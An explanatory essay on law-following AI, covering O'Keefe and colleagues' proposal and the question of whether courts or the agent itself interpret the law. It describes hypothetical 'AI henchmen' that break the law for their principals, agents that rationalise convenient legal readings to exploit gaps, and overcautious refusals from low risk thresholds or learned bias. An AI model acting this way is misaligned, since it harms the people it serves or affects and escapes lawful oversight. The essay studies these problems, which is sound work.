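# Law-following AI and who decides what the law means

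## What law-following AI is, and what courts add to legal texts

Law-following AI is the proposal that developers build AI agents that serve the people they work for only within the law. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a computer or network to reach a goal, rather than only producing text for a person to read. For example, it might move money, file a tax return or search a suspect's email. The agent's principal is the person or body it acts for and takes instructions from. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders from its principal and also refuses to use illegal means to achieve a lawful end. The term "law-following AI" refers both to these agents and to the policy of requiring them in some settings.

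Law-following AI belongs to a young research field called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) says the field aims to support safe and ethical AI by designing systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The paper divides the field by what researchers borrow from law. Some borrow the content of legal rules and try to make AI systems comply with them. Others borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide a system's reasoning where its instructions are vague. Others borrow legal structures, such as the duties a trustee owes. Law-following AI mainly takes the first approach. Kolt and colleagues treat compliance with law as a minimum standard for good behaviour, because the law doesn't address many moral questions.

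Law in human societies includes courts as well as rules. When people disagree about what the rules mean, courts hear the disputes, rule on them and have their rulings carried out. An AI agent may have read every statute and reported case and still not be part of that process. Law-following AI therefore raises the question of whose reading prevails when an agent acts on a disputed reading of the law.

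### The 2025 proposal

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, sets out the idea at length in the *Fordham Law Review*. The four work in law schools and at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They discuss agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer, with an expert's skill. No such agent existed when they wrote, and they expect that legislation would need a less demanding definition.

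A loyal agent consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions. This definition does not settle what the agent does when the principal would gain from a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal, all things considered. A henchman may avoid most offences because fines and lawsuits would hurt its principal, in the way a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it has no aversion to lawbreaking as such, so it breaks the law when detection is unlikely or the gain is large enough.

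The main worry in the case for law-following AI is AI henchmen in government. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, out of respect for the law or fear of prison, and a would-be tyrant has to allow for that. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025), a shorter version of the argument, takes up a hypothetical from a dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court, in which a president orders the commando unit Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, backed by the threat of prosecution. AI henchmen would not fear prosecution. In the longer article's version, a "Cyber SEAL Team Six" of AI agents takes control of a candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steers it off a bridge. Less dramatic cases may be more likely, such as AI tax agents that pick political opponents for audit and leave no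 record of a decision to do so.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that liability after the fact has a place, but they think it is weak where they are most worried, in government use of AI agents, because immunity doctrines shield governments and their officials from many lawsuits. They would rather build agents that refuse to break the law, and they point out that the law already places similar limits on corporations. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Similarly, under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, describes this reliance on orthodox agency doctrine as deliberate.

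Existing law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so an instruction that they "follow the law" has no legal duties to refer to. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare it to telling cows or rocks to follow the law. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", which they define as entities that the law recognises as capable of actions of their own and on which it imposes duties. Lawyers are used to entities with protected interests and few or no duties, such as young children, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan see no logical bar to AI agents having duties without rights. They acknowledge that the historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model.

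The case for giving AI agents legal duties rests on what they can do. O'Keefe and colleagues think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They add that an agent's duties don't reduce the responsibility of its developer and user. Some readers will doubt that a machine can have the intent that many offences require. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts could infer something like intent from instructions, training and behaviour, or that legislators could write parallel offences, with no mental element, for agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes the related point that agents that take consequential actions will either comply with the law or violate it in their behaviour, whatever their legal classification.

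O'Keefe and colleagues care far more about AI agents obeying the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) than about jaywalking, and they leave the exact list of laws to later research. They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they are open to letting an agent sometimes take an action that it judges may be illegal. Such an agent needs a legal risk threshold, a probability of illegality above which it declines to act. A threshold of zero would paralyse it because the law is often uncertain, and O'Keefe and colleagues think that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan feel strongly about requiring law-following agents only for the government's most coercive domestic powers, including surveillance, prosecution and incarceration. They profess no strong opinion about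 requiring agents that private people control to be law-following.

Law-following AI differs from an older idea with a similar name. Writers on law and computing long pictured a law-abiding machine as one into which programmers had hard-coded a small, fixed set of rules, like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Legal scholars who took the idea seriously mostly doubted it, because someone would have to translate each statute or court order into formal code, which is hard to do with legal language. Language models don't need that translation, since they can work with statutes and judgments as written. O'Keefe had proposed the new version in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, which he compiled in 2022. In those posts, the "laws" could be any defined set of rules of human origin. The article develops and modifies those ideas, and ties them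 to the actual law of a democratic state. The move from hard-coded rules to natural language also changes who interprets the law. With hard-coded rules, a programmer interpreted the law before the machine ran, and anyone with access to the code could look up the result. An agent that works from natural language interprets the law itself, case by case, when it acts.

### Law instead of a developer's values

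O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that law is a better constraint than the alternatives. AI researchers call a system intent-aligned if it does what its principal wants. This makes it controllable but also useful to criminals. So developers add their own limits, usually ethical ones, and the result is called value-alignment. But the developers are a small group whose values many people do not share. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to depict white couples while depicting couples of other races. The backlash fed a wider suspicion that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products.

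AI systems therefore need a constraint that goes beyond the user's wishes and is more legitimate than the developer's preferences. O'Keefe and colleagues propose law, for two main reasons. First, they argue that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, because elected legislatures make it, subject to checks that include review by independent judges. Second, questions about law are easier to resolve than questions about ethics. People broadly agree that the authoritative sources of law are the constitution, statutes, regulations and case law, but they have no comparable agreement about ethics. Legal rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims, and a legal argument is easier to assess than a moral one. Where disagreement remains, law, unlike ethics, has established processes for "authoritatively resolving disputes" over what it means and whether it applies.

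The argument from legitimacy holds only to the extent that the state is democratic and its laws are tolerable. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and most people would agree. But somebody has to decide which laws are too unjust to follow, and if the developer decides, the system's behavior in these extreme cases again depends on the developer's values.

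The argument about resolvability fails to distinguish the law's authoritative sources from its processes for resolving disputes. The sources are texts, which a developer can include in a model's training data or let an agent search with a tool. The processes belong to institutions and consist of judges, parties, hearings, deadlines and officers who carry out orders, none of which can be copied into a model. Even if a developer trained an agent on the whole of American law, courts would still have to settle disputes about what it means. They can help with a dispute about the agent's conduct only if someone can bring it to them and the outcome affects what the agent does.

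O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote to their sentence about resolving disputes. They quote an AI safety textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who warns that written law must always be interpreted before it is applied, so a legal system with human decision-makers would have to stay involved. He adds that law is legitimate only when its interpreter is democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the passage for comparison and do not say how much of it they accept. If they accept all of it, an agent's own reading of a statute cannot by itself have the legitimacy that led them to choose law.

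Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) observe that AI companies have no court to interpret such documents. They imagine Claude preparing a chemical manufacturer's groundwater reports for regulators and working out over several months that the figures are false and the local aquifer is contaminated. Claude raises the problem, but the company dismisses it. What Claude should do next depends on how one reads its constitution. A law-following agent is better placed in one respect, because courts interpret statutes, but whether those courts can constrain the agent is a separate question.

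### What a court does that a statute book does not

Prisons are a useful example because O'Keefe and colleagues list prison administration among the areas of government with a high potential for abuse. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments" but doesn't mention medicine. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the Supreme Court derived a rule about prison health care from that phrase. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the case to show that intentional interference with treatment a doctor has prescribed violates the amendment, while an accidental failure to provide care ordinarily gives the prisoner no claim. Suppose a prison runs its pharmacy through an AI agent, and the warden tells the agent to stop one prisoner's medicine.

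The agent bases its decision on the warden's account. If the prisoner sues, though, a court has to hear both sides. The prisoner may testify that the prescription was still in force and the warden that the doctor had withdrawn it, and each can challenge the other's evidence. The judge or a jury then decides who is right about the prescription and what the warden knew. Under *Estelle* the outcome depends on these facts, because the same missed doses are unconstitutional if the warden meant to interfere with the treatment, but ordinarily not if there was a mix-up. Statutes and past cases don't contain them, so the court has to rely on evidence about this prison and this prisoner.

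Judges also commonly give reasons for their decisions. According to Kolt and colleagues, giving reasons lets other people oversee a decision they could not watch being made, and treats the person affected as someone who is owed an explanation. In American administrative law, whether an official's act was lawful can depend on the stated reasons for it.

The court's judgment also binds the parties, unlike the opinion of even a very good lawyer. The warden is free to prefer another lawyer's opinion, but once the court has ruled and any appeals are over, he must comply even if he is still convinced that the judge misread the Constitution. Interpretive authority is this power to settle what a law means, so that others must treat the answer as settled even if they think it is wrong. A court doesn't need to be the best legal reasoner available to have this authority, and a machine wouldn't acquire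 it just by reasoning better than any judge.

The ruling also affects people who were not part of the case. In countries with a common-law tradition, such as the United States and England, lower courts must follow the precedents of the courts above them. Judges in continental Europe are formally freer, though in practice they pay close attention to higher courts' decisions. Through a series of such decisions, a phrase about punishment came to apply to a prison pharmacy. Kolt and colleagues count this process among the strengths of law as a guide for AI, because real disputes test the rules and the rules become more complete as decisions accumulate.

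Appeals can correct many of the mistakes courts make. In *Estelle*, a trial judge threw out the prisoner's complaint, an appeals court reinstated it, and the Supreme Court then announced the general rule but held that the complaint against the prison's chief doctor did not meet it. Finally, a court can enforce its rulings by ordering the prison to resume the medicine, awarding the prisoner damages, or fining or jailing people who defy its orders. It can also cancel official acts, as when American courts set aside government agencies' decisions that are "not in accordance with law". Enforcement against governments is patchy because of the same immunities that led O'Keefe and colleagues to want lawfulness built into the agent.

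An AI agent still has to make legal judgments on the spot, because courts are slow and expensive and usually act only after somebody sues. Most legal questions that arise in a working day never reach a court. An agent that handles thousands of prescriptions a week has to decide for itself, or with whatever advice it can get quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues note that even consulting a human lawyer on every legal question would dramatically reduce its efficiency. Like a pharmacist, the agent cannot take each decision to a judge, so the useful question is how it can rely on courts without doing so.

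### Reading courts, predicting them and answering to them

An agent can use courts as a source by reading their past rulings, such as *Estelle*, and reasoning from them to the case at hand. Everything those courts did, from the hearing to the reasons, reaches the agent as information. A developer can arrange this with training data and a search tool, without any court's cooperation.

An AI agent can also interpret the law by predicting what a proper court would decide if the case came before it. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss this as one option, alongside letting the agent act on its own considered judgment. They see its appeal in the link to an existing human source of interpretive authority. That link is real but weak, because the agent makes the prediction itself. No court has heard the parties, and the prediction neither binds anyone nor gives them a ruling to appeal.

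Or a court can be the final judge of the agent's conduct. Someone whom the agent has harmed, or whose order it has refused, can bring the dispute to a judge. If the judge rules against the agent, whoever runs it must stop or undo what it did. The agent then treats the ruling as the law, even where its own reading was different. O'Keefe and colleagues touch on this in their research agenda, where they worry that a single trial judge might change the interpretation of the law for all law-following agents at once. They suggest that a panel of judges, drawn at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. They would have reason to worry only if rulings reached the agents, but they don't explain how that would happen.

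An agent can have the first kind of reliance without the other two. The pharmacy agent might know *Estelle* and every later case, conclude that the warden's instruction is permitted, and stop the medicine. It might do this without considering how a judge would rule and without any judge being able to change what it does next time. The reverse is also possible. A prisoner can sue the officials who run an AI henchman, unless the officials are immune, and may win even though the henchman considers past rulings only as a danger to its principal.

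People act on their own readings of the law all the time without taking over the work of the courts, because those readings are provisional. A landlord may decide, for example, that a clause in the lease allows a rent increase, and send the tenant a letter. The tenant can contest it, and if a judge disagrees with the landlord, the judge's reading replaces the landlord's whether or not the landlord is persuaded. An AI agent's reading is provisional in the same way only if someone who disputes it can take the dispute to court and the court's ruling can then replace the agent's reading. Scale adds to the difficulty, because one developer's model may apply the same reading in every prison that uses it, whereas a hundred wardens and pharmacists would have disagreed among themselves and given the courts different readings to choose between.

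The dispute about law-following AI depends on which of these forms of reliance the designers provide. If an agent only reads past rulings, or only forecasts new ones, it acts on a judgment produced by its developer's training, however faithfully the developer tried to make it track the law. If the agent also answers to a court, it can misread the law as easily as a landlord can, but a judge still makes the final decision.

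## The view that an agent should judge legality for itself

In an own-judgment design, an AI agent acts on its own best reading of the law. Before it carries out an instruction, it looks up the relevant statutes and cases, reasons about how they apply, and refuses if it concludes that the instruction is illegal. It may consult past rulings and official advice, but only as evidence of what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues list this design first among the ways a law-following agent might work out its legal obligations, but they don't commit to it.

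### Why an agent might have to read the law itself

Everyone subject to a law has to interpret it before any court does. An employer works out whether she owes a worker overtime, and a driver works out whether a sign forbids parking at this hour. The law of agency also relies on people making such judgments. As O'Keefe and colleagues note, a human agent who breaks the law is personally liable even if the principal ordered it. That rule would be unfair if agents couldn't tell, at least roughly, which instructions were lawful. An AI agent that can read statutes seems able to make the same judgments.

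Having the agent ask a lawyer each time instead would be very slow. Suppose an agent in a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions a day that raise a legal question, and a lawyer needs ten minutes for each. Supervising that one agent would take about 167 hours of legal work a day, or 21 lawyers working eight-hour days. O'Keefe and colleagues still expect agents to consult human lawyers in some situations, and they think specialist "AI lawyers" could supply advice at machine speed. But an agent that consults an AI lawyer is still relying on a model's reading of the law.

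Some legal questions also never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come up in justiciable form, meaning one that a court is able and permitted to decide. An agent that could only forecast rulings would have little to forecast for such rules, but one that reasons from a rule's text and history can at least reach an answer.

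An agent that judges legality for itself is also harder to capture. If an agent accepts whatever a named official concludes about the law, anyone who controls that official, or can forge a memo in the official's name, controls what the agent treats as legal. An agent that reasons for itself can compare the memo with the statute and reject it if they conflict. This protects it much better against false claims about the law than against false claims about the facts. In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' examples, a prison warden forges a note from the prison physician directing the pharmacist to withhold a prisoner's medicine. An agent in the pharmacist's place might understand the Eighth Amendment perfectly and still withhold the medicine, because it would believe a doctor had ordered it to.

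### Law as a reason and law as a price

O'Keefe and colleagues compare the AI henchman to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. The bad man cares about the law only because it lets him predict what will happen to him. They contrast the bad man with someone who takes what the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the "internal point of view", which means accepting a rule as a standard for one's own conduct and for judging other people's.

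Suppose the fine for parking beside a fire hydrant is $50 and the chance of a ticket is one in ten. The bad man expects to pay $5 on average, so he parks there if the space is worth more than that to him. Someone with the internal point of view leaves the space empty because she treats the law itself as a reason not to park there, whether or not she thinks the rule is morally good. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can have this attitude, but O'Keefe and colleagues think developers can build agents that act as if they do.

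The bad man needs only to predict what officials will do, but a person who treats the law as a reason for acting has to form some view of what it requires before it can guide her. Hart's account therefore supports giving a law-following agent some legal judgment of its own. It leaves open whose judgment should prevail when the agent and a court disagree.

### Hart's scorer

Hart took up that problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with the example of a game. At first the players apply the scoring rule themselves, and they usually agree but sometimes quarrel. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scoring rule stays the same, and a player who announces that she has scored is still applying it, not predicting what the scorer will say. The scorer is supposed to apply the same rule and can get it wrong, but if the players disagree with the scorer, the scorer's ruling decides the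 score.

Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so players have no rule to apply and can only guess. He was arguing against the claim that law is whatever courts say it is. His example also answers the charge that an agent with its own legal judgment must be taking the courts' place, because players in an ordinary game use their own judgment throughout without displacing the scorer's authority.

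Players can judge the score for themselves only if they accept the scorer's ruling once it is made. Similarly, an agent that judges legality for itself must yield once a court rules, though it might usefully record its objections for an appeal. A prison pharmacy agent that kept withholding medicine after a judge had ordered the supply resumed, because it still thought its own argument was better, would be like a player who claimed the trophy based on a private tally.

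Yielding is easier in Hart's game than it would be for an AI agent. The scorer watches every play, whereas a court sees only the disputes that people bring to it, so most of an agent's readings would stand even if they were wrong. The scorer can also announce a ruling in a word, while a court's ruling is often a long text with reasons and exceptions, and the agent has to find it, recognise that it applies and work out what it requires. An agent could accept that rulings bind it and still read an unwelcome one so narrowly that its conduct hardly changed. Human officials sometimes do this, but the person who won the case can go back to the judge. An agent's disposition to obey courts is therefore not enough to meet Hart's condition, because someone outside the agent must also be able to establish that it has misread a ruling and get its conduct changed.

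Hart also thought that a game could tolerate a scorer's mistakes only up to a point. If the scorer routinely ignored the rule, the players would no longer be playing the same game. This limit is hard to apply to corrupt or captured courts. If a developer lets an agent decide when courts no longer deserve obedience, the agent can excuse itself from any ruling, but if the developer forbids this, the agent will keep obeying courts that a dictator has taken over. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that agents that rigorously follow an autocracy's laws could become tools of repression, and they leave the problem to later research.

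### Strange readings, convenient readings and gaps in the law

Even an honest agent might reach a strange conclusion about the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent's own study of the legal materials could lead it to "radically unorthodox" views, and that its willingness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. For example, some American law professors have argued that much of the modern federal bureaucracy is unconstitutional. Publishing that argument does not stop anyone's disability payments, but an agent that processed the payments and accepted the argument might stop them in every office that used the same model.

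A defender can reply that a law-following agent uses its legal judgment only to refuse orders, not to look for illegality to correct. An unorthodox reading of the law would then lead to a refusal, which the principal would notice and could challenge. This reply is good when the order is to kill someone, but weaker when the order is to pay benefits or hand out medicine, because refusing then causes harm and may itself be illegal.

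A better reply is that a sensible reader counts other people's disagreement as evidence. Suppose an agent finds an argument 90% convincing on its merits, but every court that has considered it has rejected it. A competent lawyer would lower her confidence a great deal, and a well-designed agent should do the same. The legal risk threshold cannot make this correction, because the agent applies it to its own estimate. An agent that declines any action it thinks has more than a 20% chance of being illegal will still go ahead if it wrongly puts the chance at 1%. The reply therefore depends on how accurate and well calibrated models' legal judgments are, which researchers have to measure.

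O'Keefe and colleagues also want some way to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation. An agent that must complete a task without using illegal means benefits from finding a reading on which those means are legal. They expect law-following agents to have strong incentives to find gaps in the law and use them before legislators can close them. Human lawyers often construct convenient readings for their clients. Courts can manage this because an opposing lawyer challenges the reading and a judge decides, but an agent that reasons alone has neither check.

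Written reasons are a partial remedy. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants considered ways to record how an agent reached its conclusion, including diagrams that set out each step of a legal argument. Other people could then find a bad step, but the agent may still have constructed a neat argument after settling on the answer. The proceedings mention a similar problem with judicial opinions, which often deliberately leave out parts of the reasoning behind them. A more direct test would give the agent the same legal question twice, with its principal's interest reversed the second time. If the agent's reading of the statute changes too, the agent is rationalising.

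Sometimes there may be no correct reading for the agent to find. Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates. Hart thought that in such cases the rule doesn't settle the question and the judge has to choose. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed, arguing that even hard cases usually have a right answer. Even if Dworkin was right, lawyers often can't agree on the answer. An agent that picks a reading in such a case and acts on it is doing something close to making law, which nobody has authorized it to do.

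The agent could instead report that the law is unsettled and leave the decision to its principal, who can take responsibility for it. This fits the idea that the agent serves its principal within the law. But when the principal is a government, its reading of any unsettled law would prevail at first, and the person affected would have to sue to challenge it.

### Would plain cases be enough?

Armies have long had to decide how much legal judgment to allow soldiers. Soldiers could not do their jobs if they stopped to research every command, but they could be made to commit atrocities if they obeyed every one. As a compromise, military law holds that a soldier should presume an order is lawful but must disobey it if it is manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality is plain to any reasonable person.

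Ghiotto, in *(Un)lawful Orders*, traces the American standard to a court-martial defence in which a soldier charged with a crime pleads that she was following orders. The defence fails if she knew the orders were unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A military appeals court said in 1995 that the duty to disobey applies only when an order requires a positive act that is a crime, and is so far beyond the commander's power "as to admit of no rational doubt". Soldiers who refuse in less obvious cases take a serious risk. One who refused an anthrax vaccination was demoted, jailed for thirty days and given a bad-conduct discharge after the courts found the order lawful.

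This arrangement resembles Hart's game. The soldier judges first, and at the court-martial a military judge rules whether the order was lawful. Under the same standard, an AI agent would refuse only when an ordinary person would see the illegality at once. That would deal with most of the difficulties above. An ordinary person would not find it obvious that the federal bureaucracy is unconstitutional, so the agent would keep paying benefits. The principal would decide unsettled questions by default. The agent would also have less room for ingenious readings, since an ordinary person would see that an instruction to kill a political rival is illegal, however clever the argument for it.

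A president can make a plainly criminal order look arguable. Ghiotto imagines a president who loses an election, refuses to leave and invokes the Insurrection Act, which allows the president to use the military inside the United States. The president then declares that the winning candidate is the cause of the insurrection and orders Seal Team Six to kill him. Ghiotto says such a justification gives the order a "gloss of lawfulness". Because the president has cited a statute and claimed constitutional authority, an officer may no longer feel able to say that the order's illegality is beyond rational doubt. The president's immunity from prosecution would not make the order lawful, but it makes the officer's refusal one of the few remaining checks.

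Ghiotto thinks that officers are badly placed to see through the legal gloss. The standard is vague and legalistic, most officers are not lawyers, and they can lose their careers or their freedom if they get it wrong. An AI agent, by contrast, could read the Insurrection Act and the relevant cases in seconds, and it would have no career to protect. But the manifestly unlawful order standard depends on what a person of ordinary sense would see, so an agent that applied it strictly would have to disregard much of what it knew. If the developer lets the agent use all its legal knowledge, the agent is again exercising its own judgment without the limit that the standard sets.

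The standard also misses less obvious abuses. An instruction to audit a list of taxpayers looks routine even if someone chose the names for political reasons, and so does a physician's note about a prisoner's medicine. Agents that presume instructions are lawful will carry these out, though preventing such abuses is a large part of the reason for wanting law-following agents in government. A legislature could require agents to use the soldier's standard for most work and a stricter one for prosecution, surveillance and prisons, but they would then exercise more judgment in the areas where their mistakes would do the most damage.

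### The developer as an unseen interpreter

An agent that judges legality for itself still learns how to do so from its training. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a fisherman whose crew had thrown undersized fish overboard to keep them from investigators. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". A textualist, who goes by the ordinary meaning of the enacted words, can easily conclude that a fish is a tangible object, as four justices did. A purposivist, who gives more weight to what the law was for, will notice that Congress passed it after a wave of corporate fraud and had financial records in mind. The fisherman won five to four. Two agents given the same statute and facts could disagree in the same way if their training had rewarded different styles of interpretation.

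In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following agent should be a textualist or a purposivist, and how it should handle rules that divide benefits between consumers and corporations. They conclude that developers must make explicit design decisions about interpretation, and that everyone else must be comfortable with agents applying those decisions automatically and on a large scale.

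The legal risk threshold is another such decision. If 1,000 instructions each have a 20% chance of being illegal, an agent with a 10% threshold refuses all of them, including about 800 lawful ones, while an agent with a 30% threshold carries out all of them, including about 200 illegal ones. No statute specifies which is better. Choosing which laws an agent follows, and how strictly, has similar effects. The proceedings describe research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Rules that regulators rarely enforce could start to have effects that legislators never intended. A developer could cause the same problem by training agents to apply a neglected rule to the letter.

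Some of these decisions happen without anyone deliberately making them. The proceedings give the example of an agent that learns during training that men commit more violent crimes than women, and then refuses a man's request that it would have granted if a woman had made it. Nobody instructed the agent to treat men differently, and the refusal might break antidiscrimination law.

A judge who puts a law's purpose above its text has to defend that choice in a published opinion, and a higher court can reject it. When a developer trains an agent to make the same choice, the preference ends up in training examples, graders' scores and the model's weights. The developer has then interpreted the law for anyone whose application the agent refuses, without taking part in the dispute. That person sees only the refusal and perhaps the agent's explanation of it.

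OpenAI recognises a version of this problem for morality in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Its models follow a chain of command rather than deciding for themselves which instructions are good for society, because if OpenAI trained them to decide based on its own views, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. Likewise, a company that trains models to decide which instructions are legal is adjudicating law on an equally broad scale, though in this case society already has institutions for that.

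### What the developers' documents provide

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an early version that forbade models to engage in illegal activity, including "directly taking illegal actions". By October 2025, the *Model Spec* (2025) had a section headed "Comply with applicable laws", which noted that the applicable legal constraints may depend on where the developer and user are. OpenAI could override this rule, but the businesses that build on its models and their users could not. The section did not name a court, lawyer or official to decide what the law requires, so in practice the model had to work it out.

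The 2025 section included one protection for people affected by a model's reading of the law. If local law required the model to omit information from an answer, beyond what the Spec itself excluded, the model had to tell the user what kind of information was missing and why. The user could then at least dispute the legal reading. But the rule covered only information in answers, and an agent that withholds a payment or a prescription affects people who may never see its output.

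OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. The description of the highest-level rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, now places more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable laws. The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants and so substitutes its own judgment. That warning concerns people's wishes rather than law, but it is in tension with letting an agent make its own legal decisions. The revised Spec also tells models to flag disagreements and to support human oversight and correction.

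The revision therefore calls for more legal compliance and less independent judgment. A model can do both if it refuses when it suspects illegality, explains why and accepts correction, but that correction comes from people in the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users direct the work within those boundaries. OpenAI reminds customers in its *Usage policies* (2026) that following its rules does not replace following the law. A customer can therefore comply with all of OpenAI's rules and still break the law, and cannot use the model's willingness to help as a defence.

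Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes it as a 79-page document that is neither a contract with users nor a list of banned outputs. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an earlier constitution included a principle telling the model to prefer responses less associated with illegal activity. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI now mostly sets rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. An approach based on character leaves more to the model's judgment, so outsiders will find it harder to predict how Claude will interpret a disputed law.

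Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which could include guidance on where to draw lines on legal advice. The legal scholar Yuval Shany criticises the constitution's section on these guidelines as brief and abstract in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Shany says it is unclear what sources the guidelines draw on or which of them takes priority. If a guideline settles how Claude reads a legal rule, a person affected by that reading may have no way to find out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) adds that some specialised models don't fully fit the document, so a reader can't assume that it describes every model Anthropic makes.

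Microsoft's draft is the most cautious about independent action. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page text, released in September 2026 and meant to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent built this way would be unlikely to act on an eccentric legal theory against its supervisor's wishes. But if the supervisor gave an illegal order, much would depend on whether the agent could refuse it while still accepting human control.

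Governments could try to take some of these interpretive choices away from companies, for example by requiring agents to follow a particular method of interpretation. In the United States, such a law might be struck down. McMullan and Frazier argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026) that regulating the contents of documents that set models' values raises free speech problems under the First Amendment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a more modest requirement, that private developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. Disclosure would make a developer's interpretation easier to see and challenge. It would also need to cover the method of interpretation and the risk threshold, because two agents told to follow the same laws can still disagree about whether an act is legal.

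## The view that an agent should predict what a court would decide

In a prediction design, an AI agent acts on its forecast of what a proper court would decide. It uses any view of its own about a statute only as evidence of how judges are likely to read it. O'Keefe and colleagues call this option more intuitively appealing than letting the agent rely on its own judgment, because it ties the agent to the courts' interpretive authority. American lawyers widely accept the Supreme Court's statement in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) that it is the job of judges to say what the law is. Conscientious people therefore give judges' interpretations special weight even when no judgment binds them.

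An agent that predicts court rulings avoids some of the problems of one that judges legality for itself. Even if it were convinced by the argument against the federal bureaucracy, it would still pay people's benefits, because it would expect courts to reject the argument. Its developer also wouldn't have to choose between textualism and purposivism, because the agent would estimate how judges combine them. In the fisherman's case, a good forecaster would have put the odds near even, whichever method it preferred. Researchers can also test the forecasts against court rulings. If an agent gives each of 100 acts a 20% chance of being unlawful and courts later rule on all of them, they should find about 20 unlawful.

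### Holmes and the bad man

The design has its roots in a theory of law that Holmes set out in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He argued that people pay lawyers because judges command the force of the state, and clients want to know when they risk running into it. A lawyer's business is therefore prediction. A lawyer leaves out that his client wore a white hat when he made a contract, because he foresees that the court will act the same way whatever the client wore. Holmes defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious".

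Holmes used the figure of the bad man, who cares only about what courts will do to him, to keep morality out of this view of law. To the bad man, a duty to keep a contract means only that he must pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes told his audience not to take this for cynicism, and called the law the "witness and external deposit of our moral life". Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that a taste for radical rhetoric led Holmes to overstate the conclusions he meant to establish.

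A designer can use forecasts without accepting Holmes's theory. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that even if the theory is wrong about what law is, people may be justified in relying on predictions when they have to act under legal uncertainty. A law-following agent would also leave out the chance of being caught, which the bad man includes in his prediction. Suppose a factory manager wants to pour solvent into a storm drain at night. There is a 2% chance that anyone will find out and sue, and a 95% chance that a court would then find the dumping unlawful. The bad man multiplies the two and gets a 1.9% chance of losing in court, while a law-following agent uses the 95%.

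### Following a court that is wrong

An agent that defers to courts will sometimes follow a ruling that it considers mistaken. The American legal scholars Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer gave the best-known argument for doing so in *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997). In *Cooper v. Aaron*, a 1958 case about Arkansas officials who resisted school desegregation, the Supreme Court declared that its interpretations of the Constitution bind all officials. Alexander and Schauer defended this claim, though by the 1990s most scholars thought that nobody could take it at face value.

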